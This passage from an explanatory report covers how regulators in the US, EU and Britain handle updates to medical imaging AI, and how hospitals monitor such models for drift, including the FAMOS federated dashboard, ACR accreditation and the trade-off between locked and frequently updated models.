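The company collects images from maker B's machines, retrains the model and tests it. If the model finds 90 of 100 cancers, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 84% to 96%, and it fails. If it finds 270 of 300, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%, and it passes. The measured sensitivity is 90% in both cases, but the smaller test's estimate is too imprecise for the model to pass.

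If the new version passes every test, the company can release it without asking FDA again. The company records the results, updates the product's instructions and tells its customers. If the version passes on maker B's images but its sensitivity on maker A's images falls to 80%, the company must record the failure and not release it.

A company may repeat a failed test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without this condition, it could keep testing until a version passed by chance. A version with a 20% chance of passing has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

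If the company then decides to use the model to predict which healthy women will later develop cancer, the plan doesn't cover the change, because that is a new intended use. A company that makes a significant change without following its plan will probably need a new submission, and FDA can take legal action if it sells the changed device without one.

In its webinar, FDA gave the example of an optical imaging system that uses an imaging drug to highlight possible cancers in real time. The plan allowed the company to make detection faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. Retraining increased processing speed by 20% with statistically equivalent performance, so the company needed no new submission. It did need one to use the system with a different dose of the drug, because the plan had not mentioned that change.

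### Changes that are hard to plan

Plans work well for acquisition shift, because a company can name the scanner it wants to add and collect images from it. A plan might have covered the Aberdeen upgrade, since FDA's guidance mentions new versions of imaging systems as well as new makes. The company could have described in advance how it would calculate and test a new threshold.

Manifestation shift is harder to plan for because nobody can specify how an unknown disease or a future treatment will look on a scan. A company can plan to retrain every year on recent cases, and in its guidance FDA asks companies how they will keep their data up to date as patients, diseases and clinical practice change. Because new cases may also follow new labelling rules, FDA asks whether the standard used to label them differs from the original one.

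Companies can also propose automatic updates or different updates for different hospitals. FDA is willing to consider both, but regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can change the model. An automatic update needs an equally reliable source of labels, but the labels in hospital records may contain the old model's mistakes.

Customers need to know when a model has changed. FDA recommends that the product's labelling mention the plan, describe the changes made under it and summarise the current performance. This would help hospitals such as the one in Tokyo where an update made rectum outlines worse, though a summary of average performance could still fail to show such a fault.

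Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 guidance also covers the company's quality-system obligations. The guidance is not binding, but the 2022 law is, and a company must follow the plan that FDA authorised.

### European and British rules

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, assesses the product. The company must submit substantial changes to the notified body, which decides whether the certificate can still cover the product.

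The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the company set them out in advance and they formed part of the original assessment. This exception resembles the American plan, but the Medical Device Regulation still applies alongside the Act.

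Under the original AI Act, these requirements would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, makers of imaging software do not yet have to meet them as of December 2026.

In Britain, an approved body designated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) assesses medical AI before hospitals can use it, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The MHRA has announced a large programme to clarify the requirements that apply before and after release. In 2023, the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published five principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be focused, transparent, and based on risk and evidence, and should consider the product's whole life. The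 principles do not create a legal right to update a product without further assessment.

British radiation rules also affect how hospitals can check a model. They require a human to sign the report on every X-ray, so a hospital can compare the software's results with a person's. If the law changed and software reported normal X-rays without a human, hospitals would lose that comparison. *Autonomous reporting* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. The sample would need to be large, because if the software missed something important in one of every 200 such X-rays, a sample of 300 would still have a 22% chance of containing no misses.

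### Who checks the models in hospitals

In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology and What Challenges Do They Face?*, Chow and colleagues (2025) interviewed radiologists in the United States and Europe. Most of the AI projects discussed had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common check was to compare the software's results with radiologists' reports by hand afterwards. Few radiologists used automated or statistical methods. The main obstacles were a lack of resources and uncertainty about how to monitor many different products.

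Interviews like these can show how monitoring works and why it fails, but not what share of hospitals monitor their models. Radiologists who agree to talk about monitoring may also be more interested in it than their colleagues are. Even if a survey found that every hospital monitored its models, that would not show the models were accurate, because a hospital could be monitoring the wrong thing.

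In newer work, Luis and colleagues describe similar obstacles. They report that hospitals often rely on user complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, and that many lack the computer systems, specialist staff and long-term funding for anything more. It is often unclear whether the hospital or the company should do the work, and there is little practical guidance on what to measure. The few working systems they cite belong to large organisations: the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs.

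Language models may make it much easier to compare an AI's results with radiologists' reports. Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, interviewed Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Her team is working out how to use language models to extract findings from the reports and compare them with the AI's results. She acknowledges that this measures agreement, not accuracy. Radiologists can then review a sample of the cases in which the two agreed or disagreed, and the team can extrapolate to the rest.

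Extrapolation is least precise for the errors that the software and the radiologist share. Suppose they agree on 9,600 of 10,000 scans. A hospital that reviewed only the 400 disagreements would find none of the cases in which both missed the disease. If a second radiologist reviews 200 of the 9,600 scans and finds two such cases, the best estimate is 96 shared misses among the 9,600, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 340.

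### Monitoring two hospital trusts from one dashboard

A small hospital could share a monitoring system instead of building its own. Luis and colleagues tested a shared system, FAMOS, at the two NHS trusts mentioned earlier. The system is federated, meaning each trust processes its X-rays on its own computers and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. The figures reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

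Besides tracking how often the products flagged each finding, FAMOS looks for unusual images. A pretrained network describes each X-ray by a long list of features, which the researchers reduced to 27 uncorrelated numbers. If $z_k$ is the number of standard deviations by which an image differs from the average on the $k$th number, its score is

$$T^2=\sum_{k=1}^{27}z_k^2.$$

The average image scores about 27, because each of the 27 terms averages 1. FAMOS flagged images that scored above 53.3.

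It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays from one trust, and the researchers judged that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems. In their breakdown of 66 X-rays, 43 showed poor positioning, 16 showed implants or other devices, and 12 had image artefacts, with some in more than one category. This breakdown is useful because staff can correct poor positioning.

However, the number of flagged images is not evidence that anything had changed, because the researchers calculated the limit from the same 898 images. They repeatedly resampled the images, found the score that 90% of each sample fell below, and chose a value near the top of those scores. This method will flag slightly less than a tenth of almost any set of images, even one with no faults. To detect drift, a hospital would have to set the limit using earlier images and count how many later ones exceeded it.

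The rise in readers' acceptance of the software's results occurred at only one of the trusts. The readers there were trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around their clinical work, while those at the other trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside. Each trust had only four readers, so individual habits could explain the difference.

FAMOS shows that two hospitals can share a monitoring system without sharing patients' images. It has not yet shown that the system would catch a real fault in time to protect patients. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

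### Accreditation in the United States

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body that accredits imaging departments, is extending accreditation to their use of AI. As a first step, it launched the ARCH-AI programme in June 2024 (American College of Radiology, 2024). Participating departments attest that they follow the programme's recommendations on equipment, procedures and oversight. The ACR has since published a practice parameter, a professional standard that it says explains how to choose AI products, test them before use, monitor their performance and protect patients' privacy.

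Formal accreditation will build on this standard. The American College of Radiology announced the programme on 1 December 2026 and will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The programme will assess whether departments test products locally before using them, train their staff and monitor performance continuously. It will also require departments to keep an inventory of their AI, and it will cover some AI that FDA does not regulate as a medical device. The college had earlier planned to retire ARCH-AI once formal accreditation existed (Radiology Business, *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*).

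Independent assessment should be more reliable than a department's own declaration, but it mainly checks procedures. A department could test its software carefully, keep excellent records and still not notice that its model misses many cancers, because it has too few confirmed cases. Accreditation makes it more likely that someone will look for a fault. There are no pilot results yet, so there is no evidence of how many faults accredited departments find.

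The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology's *Collaborate on Quality, Safety and Informatics* describes as a way to track and compare AI performance across sites. Such comparisons could help identify why a product's results change. If a product starts flagging more cases at one hospital, the cause might be the hospital's patients, its scanner or the software. If the same thing happens at every hospital that has just upgraded the same scanner, the upgrade is the likely cause. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join. Four may be too few to make such comparisons for most combinations of product and scanner.

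### Fixed versions or frequent updates

Locking a model makes testing easier and makes faults outside the model easier to find. In Aberdeen, the researchers could trace the jump in recalls to the scanner's software partly because Mia had not changed. If the company had updated Mia in the same month, the effect of that update would have been hard to separate from the effect of the scanner's software.

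A locked model can't adapt to a new scanner or treatment. A delay in updating it may harm patients, as it could have with the eye-scan system, which needed retraining before it worked well on a second device.

Frequent updates shorten that delay but create more versions to test. Suppose a company supplies 100 hospitals and updates its product three times a year. It would have three versions to test each year if all the hospitals received the same one, or 300 if each received its own. Each test needs roughly 140 cancers, as calculated earlier, so the company would need results on 420 cancers in the first case and 42,000 in the second, unless it could reuse cases.

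The best interval between updates depends on how fast a model ages and how often an update introduces a fault. Suppose a model loses $a$ percentage points of sensitivity a year, and every update restores the loss. Each update also has a probability $q$ of introducing a fault that costs $c$ points until someone repairs it after $D$ years. If the company updates the model every $u$ years, and $u$ is longer than $D$, the average loss is

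$$\frac{au}{2}+\frac{qcD}{u},$$

which is smallest when $u=\sqrt{2qcD/a}$.

If the model loses 1 point a year, and one update in ten introduces a 10-point fault that lasts six months, the best interval between updates is one year. If the model loses only 0.1 points a year, the best interval is about three years. Better testing before release lowers the chance that an update introduces a fault ($q$), and better monitoring in hospitals shortens the time a fault lasts ($D$), so both make frequent updates safer. People who favour locking models and people who favour updating them may be assuming different values for these quantities, and the published studies don't provide reliable values for most products.

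Scheduled updates are also poorly suited to sudden changes. If a scanner upgrade triples the number of flags overnight, the hospital needs a new threshold within days and can't wait for the next scheduled update. A change control plan can speed up that repair by setting the method and pass marks in advance, but someone still has to notice the upgrade.
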